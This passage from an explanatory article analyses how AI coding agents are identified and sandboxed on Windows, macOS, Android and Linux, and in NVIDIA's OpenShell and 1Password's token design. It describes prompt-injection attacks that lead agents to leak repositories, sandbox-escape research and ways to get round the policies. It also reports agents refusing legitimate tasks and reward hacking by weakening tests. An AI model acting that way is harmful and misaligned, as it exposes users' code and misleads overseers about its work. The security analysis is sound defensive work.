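Process containers are the lightest. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that on Windows they generally use AppContainer. Windows therefore checks the container's identifier as well as Alice's. This gives the container a sort of identity, which a file's permission list can include. But the container works by restricting Alice's account, and the log still names her account. If the program isn't a packaged app, Windows derives the container's identifier from a name supplied by the container's creator, so the identifier doesn't show who published the program.

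A session container creates a full new principal. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that sessions run under distinct user accounts. Windows gives each session either a local identity or one from Microsoft Entra, a login management service used by many organisations, and attributes everything in the container to that identity. Session containers resemble the agent workspace of 2025, but developers control them through the same policy file as the other containers. Origin's June 2026 analysis of MXC's source code found that a Windows component called a broker creates these sessions when a program requests them.

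Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents, because developers need their tools to respond quickly, and session isolation for agents that run for a long time or need a desktop. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses process isolation. An agent like Alice's is therefore most likely to get process isolation too, which doesn't give it its own account. It would lose access to her private key, but the ordinary log would still show her name. Microsoft's developer page mentions a partial remedy, tagging the agent's processes and tokens so that security software can attribute their activity. This could make the log much more useful, but it wouldn't give the agent separate permissions.

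The other two containers change where the program runs. A WSL container gives it Linux tools, which many coding agents expect. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that administrators can turn these containers off or limit which servers developers download images from. The second control is only a coarse check on where the code came from, since an approved server may hold thousands of images. Microsoft's security software can show which processes, files and connections a container used and link them to the Windows machine it ran on.

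In a micro-VM, the program has its own small operating system, so escaping requires a flaw in the layer that separates virtual machines. Microsoft added micro-VMs because of research on language models that learn to escape from sandboxes. One version of the micro-VM now starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory, according to documentation figures reported in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on the project, though the fast start works only on Windows.

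### Writing a policy that works

A developer rarely knows every file a build will touch in advance. A test might read a cache in Alice's home folder or a certificate in a system directory, and if the policy omits either one, the test will fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Clubic describes three modes that help with this. Enforcement mode blocks everything outside the policy. Learning mode does the same but also records the blocked attempts in a report. Permissive mode allows and records the attempts, although other Windows protections still apply. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

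In learning mode, a run may stop at the first missing file, so the developer has to correct the policy and try again. Permissive mode can show every access in one run, but it doesn't protect Alice during that run. It also records what the agent did, which may be more than the task required. If a library's documentation tricks the agent into reading her private key, the report lists the key file alongside the compiler and the test data. If the developer approves the whole report, the policy will allow the agent to read the key again.

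The stable version of MXC also has an audit option, which records a run and automatically turns the record into a policy. According to the developer's notes, the option switches off the sandbox for that run, and MXC's documentation warns developers never to use it on untrusted code. It is therefore suitable for recording an ordinary build but harder to justify for an agent, because an agent's commands come from a model that may have just read text from an untrusted source.

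How much protection the finished policy gives is uncertain. In June, Microsoft warned that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that none should be treated as a security boundary. MXC on Windows couldn't then block a particular path inside an allowed folder or limit connections to chosen hosts. Microsoft removed the warning the day before the October release, but that doesn't show that the sandbox is secure. According to the notes, blocked paths now work on Windows, but their author still regards MXC as a guard against accidents, not against a determined attacker. This is one developer's judgement, based partly on the fact that the stronger micro-VM containers are still experimental.

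The same policy can also have different effects on different systems. MXC uses existing sandboxing tools, Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The macOS version can't enforce a list of allowed internet hosts by itself, so a developer who wants one has to send the traffic through a filtering proxy.

### Have the company controls arrived?

The agent's developer normally supplies its MXC policies. An employer may also want to set limits and to recognise the agent across all the employer's systems. Microsoft planned to let employers set limits through Intune, its device-management service, and recognise agents through Entra. By late November 2026, the Intune controls had begun to arrive, but it was less clear whether the Entra identity for agents on laptops was available.

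Neither was available yet when MXC was released. In October, Microsoft announced that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported the same timing for Intune's policies. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) wrote on its Intune blog that it "is rolling out" policies that control which files and network connections MXC containers can use, for supported agents. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), a summary for administrators published the next day, described Intune's controls for local agents as a preview. Administrators could therefore start using the Intune policies on some agents, but couldn't yet rely on them for every agent in the company.

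With these policies, an employer could forbid containers on Alice's laptop from reaching the second client's code, even if the agent's developer had allowed it. Clubic reported in October that the employer's restrictions would apply independently of the developer's. But they would cover only work that runs in a container.

Intune gained a different control, also in preview, for agents that a company doesn't approve of. It marks a laptop as noncompliant if a forbidden agent is installed, and the company can then block that laptop from its data. The administrator identifies the agent by its MSI product code, which the publisher writes into a Windows installation package. The code can identify an honest publisher's product, but it is weaker than a signature because another publisher can use any code, and a program that Alice copies into a folder has no product code. The block also applies to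 the whole laptop, so Alice loses access along with her agent.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was extending Entra Agent ID, its identity scheme for agents, to local agents, including those its security software discovers. Each agent would have an identity separate from its user's. If Alice's agent began behaving suspiciously, her employer could cut off the agent's access to company services and let her continue working.

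Microsoft (2026) listed such controls for local agents among the highlights of its November announcement for Agent 365, the service that organisations use to keep track of their agents. It gave more detail about agents on cloud platforms, including those of Amazon, Google and Salesforce. These agents were already receiving Entra identities automatically, and Microsoft expected to finish that rollout in December. For coding agents on Windows, Microsoft still wrote on its developer page in late November that Entra "will help" tell an agent's actions from a person's.

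### macOS and iOS

On a Mac, as on other systems, an agent that Alice starts from a terminal runs under her account. macOS also asks the user before a program opens certain folders, such as Documents and Desktop. The request names the program that macOS considers responsible for the process, which for a command-line tool is usually the terminal app. If Alice gives the terminal access, other tools she starts there get it too. macOS could in principle ask about the agent itself, because it can identify the agent by its signature.

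A developer can avoid this by distributing the agent as an ordinary Mac app, so that macOS's permission prompts name that app. The developer can also opt into the App Sandbox, which restricts the app and the programs it starts to the app's own files, files that the user selects, and other resources named in the app's entitlements (permissions listed in its code signature). This comes closer than the Windows design to tying permissions to a program, but the principal is the whole app, so an email app's search box and its agent share one identity.

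The separation is stricter on iOS, where every app runs in a sandbox and an ordinary app can't start a shell or other command-line programs. Alice's coding agent couldn't work there in its present form. An iPhone agent usually acts on other apps through functions that their developers choose to offer.

Apple's framework for such functions is App Intents. The developer of a calendar app might define an action that creates an appointment and takes a title and a time. Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool, can run the action, and the calendar app's own code carries it out with the calendar app's permissions. The assistant never needs to open the calendar's files. This usefully limits an agent to the actions that developers have defined, but it doesn't give the agent its own account or file permissions.

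### Android

Android gives every app its own user ID, so an agent that comes as an app becomes a principal when it is installed. Android 16 added AppFunctions, which lets such an agent use other apps. As with App Intents, an app declares the functions it offers and carries them out itself. The calling app needs a special permission to use them.

Android also gives the app that offers a function the caller's package name and signing information. A notes app could use this code identity to check which publisher's key signed the agent, then accept requests from one company's assistant and refuse all others. This check matters because the notes app acts with its own authority and could become a confused deputy if it carried out every request.

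The identity still belongs to the host application. If an assistant app runs one agent for Alice's shopping and another for her email, a notes app that both agents call receives the same package name and signature from each. Neither shows whether Alice pressed a button in the assistant or a model chose the action after reading a web page. For Android to separate the two agents, the developer would have to distribute them as two apps, each with its own user ID.

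### One Linux account per agent

Linux distributions already include the software for a similar arrangement, but users generally have to set it up themselves. An administrator can create an account called `alice-agent` with user ID 1001, add an entry to the repository's permission list that lets this account read and write, and set a default so that new files get the same entry. Alice then starts the agent with `sudo`, the standard command for running a program as another user.

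Sharma and Shah recommend a stable principal for each agent, and the most direct way to provide one is a dedicated account. But if five developers share a server and each uses the same three agents, a separate account for every pairing of developer and agent would mean fifteen accounts. With only one account per agent, an agent working for Alice could open whatever a colleague had shared with it.

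Temporary accounts need less upkeep. The service manager systemd, which most Linux distributions use, can assign an unused user ID when a service starts and release it when the service stops. An agent could use one for an afternoon. But the system may later give the same ID to something else, so the ID isn't the stable principal that Sharma and Shah want, and an investigator would need to know the time of an action to identify the agent that performed it.

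Linux can also record which user started the agent, even if the agent runs under a different account. When Alice logs in, the audit system stores her user ID as a login ID, which her processes normally keep even after `sudo` changes the account they run under. When the agent opens a file, the audit record can then show both the account the agent runs under (user 1001) and the one Alice logged in with (user 1000). This works only if she starts the agent from her own session, because a background service that starts with the computer normally has no login ID. The kernel also doesn't use the login ID to decide whether the agent may open the file.

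Even this record would leave most of the gaps that Sharma and Shah identify. It connects the agent to Alice but not to the failing test she asked it to repair. If she gives the same agent two tasks at once, both run as user 1001 with login ID 1000, and the log doesn't distinguish them. The account also doesn't help limit the agent to one branch, because the kernel can't read the branch name in an encrypted request.

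### Agents as ordinary processes

*Quine* (2026) describes a runtime in which each agent is an ordinary process on Linux or a similar system. The agent's identity is its process ID, the number the kernel assigns to every running process. The agent receives work and returns results through the standard input and output streams that command-line programs use, and it keeps its state in memory, environment variables and files. To delegate part of a task, it starts another copy of itself as a child process.

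Running each agent in its own process makes agents easier to manage than running several inside a single harness process. If one of Alice's sub-agents gets stuck, she can find it in the process list and stop it without stopping the others. The kernel can limit the sub-agent's memory, and the parent process can tell from its exit status whether it succeeded.

A process ID doesn't provide separate permissions. If Alice starts an agent under her own account, every sub-agent inherits her user ID and can open her private key. The process ID also lasts only as long as the process, and the kernel can then reuse it. If the agent keeps state in environment variables, Alice's other processes may be able to read them.

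An administrator could run each agent process under its own account. A sandbox such as Bubblewrap could also hide some files from the process and block selected system calls. Neither measure checks which program is using the account. If Alice uses `sudo -u alice-agent` to run a modified copy of the agent, the kernel starts the copy under that account, and it can open everything she shared with the original.

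## How are permissions tied to a particular binary?

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for AI agents, checks which program is acting, but only for network connections. Each policy entry pairs destinations with executables, and a program can connect only if the same entry covers both. The result of that check stays on the user's machine, so the company that hosts the user's code receives a request and a credential but can't tell which program sent them. In July 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a design in which a trusted app on the user's laptop checks the agent's code signature and vouches for the agent to outside services.

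### How OpenShell identifies the caller

According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a developer can run the OpenShell sandbox on an ordinary workstation. OpenShell puts the agent, and everything the agent starts, in a container or a virtual machine. A component called the supervisor controls outgoing connections and denies any that the policy doesn't list, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. A program can't get around this by ignoring its proxy settings, because the container has no network access of its own.

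The supervisor can't rely on a program to identify itself. *Sandbox Architecture*, a document from OpenShell's code repository, describes how a version from spring 2026 identified programs on Linux. Suppose a program in the sandbox asks OpenShell's proxy to connect it to GitHub. The proxy looks up the request's source port in the kernel's table of connections, which gives the number of the socket, the kernel's object for one end of the connection. The proxy then searches the open files of the agent's process and its descendants until it finds the process that holds this socket. The kernel keeps a link from every process to its executable, so the proxy can follow the link, note the path and hash the file. It then does the same for the process's parent, the parent's parent, and so on.

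The proxy passes the executable's path, the ancestors' paths, the host and the port to a policy engine, which looks for a matching entry. The lookup takes microseconds. If the proxy can't identify the program, for example because the sandbox isn't running on Linux, it denies the connection.

The same version also collected file paths from each process's command line. NVIDIA's June 2026 edition of the security guidance explains that this was for script interpreters such as Python, whose command line normally includes the script. The current version uses these paths only for diagnostics, never to authorise a connection. This is sensible because whoever starts a program can put almost anything on its command line.

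OpenShell's file rules don't depend on the executable. They list the folders that programs in the sandbox can read or write, and the agent, Git and the test program all get the same list. By default, system folders are read-only, and programs can write to the working folder and the folder for temporary files. None of these programs can access Alice's private key unless somebody adds its folder to the list.

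### A policy for three programs

To repair the test, Alice's agent must connect to its model provider, to PyPI (the public index of Python packages) for a library, and to GitHub for the latest code. A different program makes each connection.

| Entry | Destination | Listed executable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's model provider | `/usr/local/bin/agent` |
| Packages | PyPI's download servers | `/usr/local/bin/uv` |
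| Code | GitHub | `/usr/bin/git` |

The last two entries resemble NVIDIA's examples. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) lists Git and GitHub's command-line tool under its GitHub entry and has a separate entry for PyPI. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent to only* (2026) lists the package installers pip and uv for PyPI. Alice's policy uses uv because it is a compiled program. Since pip is usually a Python script, OpenShell would detect only the shared Python interpreter.

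NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access so each tool only reaches* (2026) explains that a network connection is allowed only if a single policy entry matches both the executable and the destination. For example, if the agent and PyPI both appear in the policy but never in the same entry, the agent can't contact PyPI itself.

OpenShell also accepts a connection if one of the caller's ancestors matches the entry. The table shows how much this changes.

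| Attempted connection | If only the caller could match | With ancestors, as in OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts its model provider | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent contacts PyPI or GitHub itself | Denied | Denied |
| uv downloads a library from PyPI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Git's helper program contacts GitHub | Denied | Allowed |
| uv, started by the agent, contacts the model provider | Denied | Allowed |
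| A test started by the agent contacts the model provider | Denied | Allowed |
| The same test contacts PyPI or GitHub itself | Denied | Denied |
| Any of these programs contacts an outsider's server | Denied | Denied |

The last row covers the simplest version of the attack on Alice. If a library's documentation leads the model to try to send a "diagnostic report" to an outsider's server, the connection fails whether the harness makes it or starts another program to make it. The packages entry also makes it harder to leak code through PyPI. Uploads normally go to a different address from downloads, so a policy that lists only the download servers stops the agent from publishing the repository as a package.

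GitHub is a more useful destination for an attacker because anyone can open an account there. The documentation could give the agent the address of the attacker's repository and a password for it, and Git could then push Alice's code there. NVIDIA warns that every allowed destination is a possible route for leaking data.

A policy can also restrict the requests that a program sends. OpenShell's proxy decrypts ordinary HTTPS traffic, so it can check each request's method and path. Git uses one path to fetch code and another to push it, and both include the repository's name. Alice could therefore allow fetches from her employer's repository and block all pushes. She would have to turn enforcement on, because by default OpenShell only logs requests that break these rules. Path rules can't limit the agent's pushes to one branch, because Git sends the branch name in the body of the request.

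### Ancestors and broad paths

Git shows why a policy might need to check a process's ancestors. To connect over HTTPS, Git starts a separate helper program, which opens the connection. The policy lists `/usr/bin/git` but not the helper, so a rule that checked only the program opening the connection would block every fetch. OpenShell allows the fetch because Git is the helper's parent.

Accepting ancestors also gives programs permissions that Alice might not expect. Every program the agent starts has the agent as an ancestor, so the model entry lets them all contact the provider. In NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, an executable has only one field, its path, so Alice can't specify that the agent's path should count only when the agent is the caller. A malicious test could use this permission to upload the repository to an outsider's account at the same provider, if the provider's service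 accepts uploads. Request rules could block some of these uploads, but the agent itself has to send parts of the repository to the provider to work.

Suppose a build fails because some program can't reach PyPI, and Alice fixes it by adding the agent to the packages entry. Now every program that the agent starts can reach PyPI, and the line for uv makes almost no difference. Listing the shell would likewise let every program that the shell starts reach PyPI.

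A test that can't contact GitHub itself can still start Git and use Git's permission. Singularity's access rules had to match the whole chain of programs, so they could allow Git when a user's shell started it and refuse it when a test did. OpenShell needs only one match in the chain. Its code entry therefore restricts which program communicates with GitHub, but not which program determines what is sent.

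A broad path pattern also weakens the policy. In a path, `*` stands for any single component and `**` for any number of them. If the packages entry listed `/**`, every program in the sandbox could reach PyPI. A narrower pattern can be just as weak if it covers a folder the agent can write to. If Alice kept her Python tools inside the repository and allowed everything in that folder, the agent could copy a general-purpose download program there, and OpenShell would let it connect. NVIDIA recommends keeping patterns narrow and using them only where the exact path varies, as it does between Python environments.

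Someone has to find the right executable paths for each agent. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy in May 2026 fully covered Claude Code but had no entries for Codex. OpenShell would deny Codex's requests to its model until the user supplied the destinations and executables. NVIDIA's companion project NemoClaw automates part of this work by using the chosen model provider to generate a policy entry that lists the agent's executables.

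Alice can also add destinations while the sandbox is running. When a program tries to reach an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to her. If she approves, the new permission lasts until she destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA tested policy changes in twelve sessions, ten of 30 minutes and two of two hours, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. These results are encouraging for the safety of policy changes but are weak evidence on whether an agent could get around the check on executables.

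### Trust on first use

A path rule accepts any file at that path, so OpenShell also checks the file's contents. When the sandbox first observes an executable that could authorise a connection, it stores the file's SHA-256 digest. On later connections, it compares the file's current digest with the stored one and denies the connection if they differ or if the evidence is missing or contradictory. OpenShell checks the executables of ancestor processes as well as the caller's.

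Security engineers call this *trust on first use*. The system accepts the first identity without proof and then requires later ones to match it. The remote-login program `ssh` usually treats servers this way. It prompts Alice to accept a server's key the first time she connects and warns her if the key later changes.

This means Alice doesn't have to look up digests or add them to the policy, which has no field for them. But the first file has to be genuine. If an attacker replaces Git before the sandbox starts, OpenShell stores the digest of the malicious copy and would then reject the real Git as a change. If the attacker replaces Git later, OpenShell denies the new file.

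For programs in system folders, the stored digest is mostly a second line of defence, because programs in the sandbox normally can't write there. It is more useful for a tool inside the repository, because the agent can overwrite that tool. The digest doesn't help if the policy allows every program in a writable folder, because a program that the agent adds under a new name has no earlier digest to compare it against.

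The digest also covers only the program's file, but a process can run code from elsewhere. OpenShell blocks the system calls that a program would normally use to write into another program's memory. On Linux, however, whoever starts a program can often make it load an extra library by setting an environment variable. The agent could use this method to run its own code inside a Git process without changing the digest of Git's file. That code could still contact only the destinations that the policy allows.

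A legitimate update can stop the agent from working. Suppose Alice installs a new version at the same path while the sandbox is running. The digest no longer matches, so OpenShell stops the agent from contacting its model. NVIDIA recommends restarting the sandbox's runtime after an intentional replacement so that the runtime can record a new digest. After the restart, OpenShell accepts whatever file is at that path.

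OpenShell therefore identifies a program by its hash within a run, but only by its path across runs. It doesn't check the publisher's signature, so it can't distinguish a genuine update from a modified copy. To find out which one she has, Alice must verify the file herself before she restarts the sandbox.

### From a local signature to an outside service

After OpenShell allows a connection, the service at the other end still needs a credential. OpenShell keeps the real credential out of the sandbox. The agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when a request goes to an approved destination. This makes the credential hard to steal, but if it belongs to Alice, GitHub will still log the agent's requests under her name only.

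*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes 1Password's reference architecture for giving the agent a name that outside services can check. The architecture combines existing and emerging standards instead of defining a new protocol. It starts from two weaknesses of an ordinary laptop. Some cloud servers have hardware that can certify exactly which program is running, but a typical laptop can't do this for an individual process, so the agent can't prove its own identity. Alice's other programs can also reach any secret the agent holds, as Li and colleagues found with environment variables, so the agent shouldn't hold a long-lived key.

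The design gives both jobs to a *local trust anchor*, a separate signed app that Alice already trusts, such as her password manager. When she installs it, the app creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected hardware (the Secure Enclave on a Mac or the TPM on a Windows machine). It registers the public key with an authorization server, which issues access tokens for outside services. If Alice's employer manages the laptop, the employer's management system can back the registration. On a personal laptop the evidence is weaker, so the server grants narrower permissions and prompts Alice to log in again more often.

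When the agent then asks for an identity token, the trust anchor has the operating system check the calling program's code signature and publisher. If the signature is valid and the publisher is the expected one, the trust anchor issues a token that lasts at most ten minutes and signs it with the key in the protected hardware. Culea describes the check for macOS and Windows, and an earlier post by 1Password also mentions Linux's file-integrity system, IMA.

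The token's format comes from SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running software a name that other systems can verify. The name includes the agent's publisher, its type and a number for the running copy, for example `agent/example-software/coding-agent/42`. The publisher's part comes from the signature that the trust anchor checked, so a program can't just claim to come from a well-known publisher. If Alice runs two copies of the same agent, they get different names, whereas a shared Linux account wouldn't separate them.

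Alice proves her identity separately, for example with a security key, and receives a token that represents her authority. The agent sends her token and its own to the authorization server. This step, called *token exchange*, is part of OAuth, the standard that many websites use to give an app limited access to someone's account. The server checks the agent's token against the public key that the trust anchor registered, applies its own policy and returns a new access token. The new token's `sub` (subject) field names Alice, and its `act` (actor) field names the agent. When the agent uses this token, the code-hosting service can record that this copy of the agent acted for Alice.

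The server never examines the agent. It trusts the trust anchor because of the registration, and the trust anchor trusts the operating system's signature check. If either misidentifies the program, the server will too.

Culea requires the new token to carry fewer permissions than Alice has. The token-exchange standard allows this but doesn't require it, so a server could follow the standard and still give the agent all of Alice's permissions. Implementations can also assign the subject and actor roles differently. In an example from Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents*, the agent is the subject and Alice is the actor, the reverse of 1Password's arrangement. A service that expected one form and received the other could record that Alice had acted for her agent.

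For each action, the agent also needs a second token that lasts about a minute. Before acting, the agent declares what it intends to do. The token contains a hash of that declaration and works only for the tool involved. In Culea's example, a coding assistant is opening a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) when it reads a planted instruction to delete the release branch and push to production. The service refuses because the agent has no token for those actions.

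A misled agent could still ask for one, because its own software supplies the declaration. The server would then have to refuse, which it could do because the access token covers only pull requests on one repository. In this example, the narrow permission seems to provide most of the protection. Culea accepts that the hash proves only what the agent declared, not that the action serves Alice's purpose.

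### What 1Password has shipped

1Password has built only part of this architecture, which Culea presents as a direction for the industry that nobody has yet fully implemented. The first product based on it, 1Password for Claude, uses 1Password's own app as the trust anchor.

| Part of the design | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking the agent's code signature before it gets anything | Shipped |
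| User approval of each request | Shipped |
| Short-lived access, with no long-lived key for the agent | Shipped |
| A log of what the user granted | Shipped |
| SPIFFE names for agents | Proposed |
| Token exchange that names both the user and the agent | Proposed |
| A separate token for each action | Proposed |
| Continuous revocation signals to outside services | Proposed |

The shipped parts control whether the agent may use Alice's credentials, but the parts that would let an outside service identify which agent is acting are still missing. An undated 1Password product page lists a local broker for agents' credentials and an attestation feature as "Coming soon".

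1Password has a related integration with OpenAI's Codex. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that, once the user approves, it puts a secret into an authorised process without writing the secret to disk or showing it to the model. In 1Password for Claude, according to Culea, the agent never gets sensitive values.

Other companies already offer the server's part of the design. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* describes a product that exchanges tokens for agents and can use SPIFFE for stronger proof of an agent's identity. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* reports that Uber exchanges tokens at each step between a person, an agent and a tool, so that the record includes the whole chain. Both accounts come from vendors, and neither shows that the signature check on a laptop works well enough to support such a chain.

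### What a signature check on a laptop can't prove

Culea calls the operating system's signature check a strong signal, but not proof backed by hardware. Someone who controls the operating system could make the check return the wrong answer, and the protected key would then sign a token for the wrong program. A laptop managed by an employer gives better assurance than a personal one, but Culea concedes that the attack is possible on both.

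Another program running under Alice's account could copy a token from the agent's memory and use it until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit the damage but don't prevent the theft. A malicious program could instead start the genuine agent and give it instructions. The signature would be valid because the program asking for a token would be Alice's agent. The main defence against this is her approval, which works only if she notices that she didn't start the task.

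Culea also acknowledges that services have no standard way to signal that they have detected prompt injection. The design keeps access tokens away from the model by having a separate component add them to outgoing requests, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal one. But the model can still misuse whatever access Alice has granted. Agents that run inside a browser face further risks from malicious extensions and web pages, which the design only partly addresses.

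### The same agent under both designs

OpenShell and 1Password's architecture both start from the program file, but they identify it differently and use the result for different purposes.

| | OpenShell | 1Password's full architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The executable's path, with a digest recorded at first use | The publisher in the code signature, the type of agent and the running copy |
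| Who checks | OpenShell's supervisor and runtime | The trust anchor, using the operating system's signature check |
| When | At each new connection | Each time the agent requests an identity token |
| What a match provides | A connection to the listed destination | A token that the agent can exchange for access on Alice's behalf |
| After a legitimate update | Denied until the runtime restarts | Accepted, if the publisher's identity is unchanged |

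1Password's trust anchor can accept version 2 of an agent immediately and refuse a modified copy that lacks a valid signature. OpenShell blocks both during a run and accepts both after a restart. If a malicious build were signed with the publisher's stolen key, OpenShell would also block it during a run and accept it after a restart, while the trust anchor would accept it as the genuine agent.

OpenShell has an advantage if Alice compiles an open-source agent herself, because it needs only the path. The trust anchor would have no publisher's signature to check, so it couldn't give the agent a publisher's name. OpenShell also rechecks the program at each connection. Under 1Password's design, an outside service receives only the tokens, so it can't check whether the program using them is the one that requested them.

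A company could combine the two approaches. Biometric Update reported in September 2026 that IBM's Agent Identity works with OpenShell and can record the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. OpenShell could then control which executable reaches the code-hosting service, and the service could see from the token that the agent is working for Alice. The company would still have to decide how the component that issues the token identifies the agent. If that component checked only the executable's path, a malicious program installed at that path could receive a token in the genuine agent's name.

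## Does the binary settle what the agent will do?

Even if Alice's laptop always identifies her agent correctly, from a valid signature on an unmodified file, she doesn't know what the agent will do with her repository. A compiler normally turns the same source code and settings into the same output, so testing one copy shows a lot about how every other copy will behave. But an agent's program file usually contains only the harness. The model that chooses the agent's actions runs on a server that the publisher's signature doesn't cover.

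In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) object to the identities that operating systems and cloud platforms use now. They point out that the same binary takes on a different function when it connects to other tools and skills, and may behave differently with another model, even though its user ID and signature stay the same.

Suppose Alice's agent repairs a test on Monday, then on Friday repairs another and also deletes a folder it had previously left alone. Its executable has the same hash on both days. A colleague may have changed the prompt by adding a file of instructions for coding agents to the repository. The agent's memory may have changed, since many harnesses save notes from one session and include them in the model's input in the next. Alice may have added a skill, a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for it. The provider may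 have started serving a different model. Or nothing may have changed, because a model's output is partly random and the same input can lead to different actions.

A publisher could sign some of this. The seal on a macOS app already covers the files inside the app, so it can include the harness's standing instructions and any bundled skills. But the publisher can't sign Alice's request in advance, the notes her agent will make next week, or the documentation of a library the agent hasn't read yet. Skills she adds later are a particular gap, because they run with all of the agent's credentials. Steinder and Franke cite a survey that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of skills.

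Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem. Alice's browser keeps the same signature whichever website it opens, even though each one sends it new code to run. Browser makers dealt with this by separating websites from one another inside the browser. Li and colleagues found no such separation inside coding agents.

### Python can be any program

A code identity can fail even earlier if the harness is a script, because the system may identify only the interpreter that runs it. For example, if a Python script saves a password in the macOS keychain, the keychain records the Python interpreter as the program that may read it. Any other script that Alice runs with the same interpreter can then read the password without a prompt, and so can her agent if it can start Python.

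SELinux does better if Alice runs the script directly, because the kernel can use the script file's own label to choose the new process's domain. But if she types `python agent.py`, the kernel starts Python, and the script is just a file that Python reads. Since version 6.14, released in 2025, the Linux kernel has also let an interpreter check whether the system would allow a given script to run as a program, but this helps only with interpreters that make the check.

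A publisher can avoid most of this by packaging the script and a private copy of the interpreter into one signed executable, which gives the harness its own hash and signature. Packaging doesn't do the same for the programs that the agent writes. To repair a test, the model may write ten lines of Python, which the harness passes to the interpreter on Alice's laptop. Those lines didn't exist when the publisher signed the agent, and the process that runs them may last less than a second. Like Python, the harness carries out instructions that arrive after it starts, and its signature doesn't cover them.

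### Permissions in the terminal's name

On a Mac, even a signed, compiled agent can get another program's permissions, because macOS usually attributes its requests for protected folders to the terminal. macOS treats each process as running on behalf of a program, called its *responsible process*, which the process normally inherits from its parent. The terminal starts the shell, the shell starts the agent, and the agent starts a copying tool, so macOS holds the terminal responsible for all of them. macOS then stores Alice's answer to each permission prompt under the terminal's code identity.

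The rule makes sense for most apps. If a photo app starts a helper program to read Alice's pictures, she needs to see the name of the app she recognises, not the helper's. In a terminal, though, the rule groups the agent with everything else she runs there, so the same signed agent can have different permissions depending on which terminal she uses. If she starts it from the terminal panel in her code editor, macOS uses the answer she gave for the editor.

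macOS has a way for a parent to give up responsibility for a program it starts, so that the child answers under its own identity, but Apple doesn't offer it as a public interface. A background service that macOS itself starts normally counts as responsible for itself. Neither arrangement would protect Alice's private key, because `.ssh` isn't one of the protected folders.

OpenShell's ancestor rule has a similar effect on network connections because it lets a program use the permissions of the program that started it.

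### How often planted instructions work

Even if the laptop identifies the harness correctly, prompt injection is still the influence Alice can control least. In a contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, attacks hidden in sources such as websites and emails succeeded 27.1% of the time, versus 5.7% for direct attacks. Those models are now old, but some coding agents still had high attack success rates in 2026 tests.

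*Beyond the Payload* (2026) includes a situation close to Alice's. A user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and one of the test files contains an outsider's instructions. The researchers measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent raised an alert.

| Coding agent and model | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 10.3% |
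| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

Each figure seems to come from 40 runs or slightly fewer, so the difference between the two Codex rows could be due to chance. The difference between Codex and OpenCode is much larger, although both used GPT-5.4. The wording of the user's request also had some effect, as the rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 fell to between 40.0% and 47.5% when the request was vaguer or misspelt.

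These results partly support code identity. The harness seems to affect the risk a great deal, so knowing which one is running is useful. But Codex had the same signature whether the attack succeeded or failed.

*CARI* (2026) also found that an attack's success depends on the harness. Its attacks inject instructions while a coding agent is working. With GPT-5.4-mini, they succeeded 84.7% of the time in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, and 61.3% of the time in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. The attacker's aim made an even bigger difference. In the two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, the attack that made the agent install an untrusted package succeeded at least 93.3% of the time, while the one that added a login key for the attacker never succeeded. *CARI* cautions that the products may have reacted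 to suspicious words in the planted text rather than to the action itself.

Outsiders also try this on real projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI agents, and ran current models on it. In one case, a small, fast model contacted an attacker's server and printed the environment variables. Stronger models did better, but sometimes they returned no answer, which blocked the legitimate task as well as the attack. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of 43 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did it in 16 runs, and in 24 others it finished the task and pointed out the injection.

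The harness could delete hidden comments before the model sees them. The study found that this eliminates the threat from such comments but also removes any legitimate instructions they contain. A publisher that made this change would release a safer agent under the same signature.

### The same permissions with a different model

An agent can also do the wrong thing without an attacker. Alice asked the agent to fix a failing test, and it could either correct the code or weaken the test until it passes. Both are edits to files in the repository, so file permissions that let the agent edit the whole repository allow either one. Weakening the test is a kind of cheating that AI researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks with similar shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the agent's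 work.

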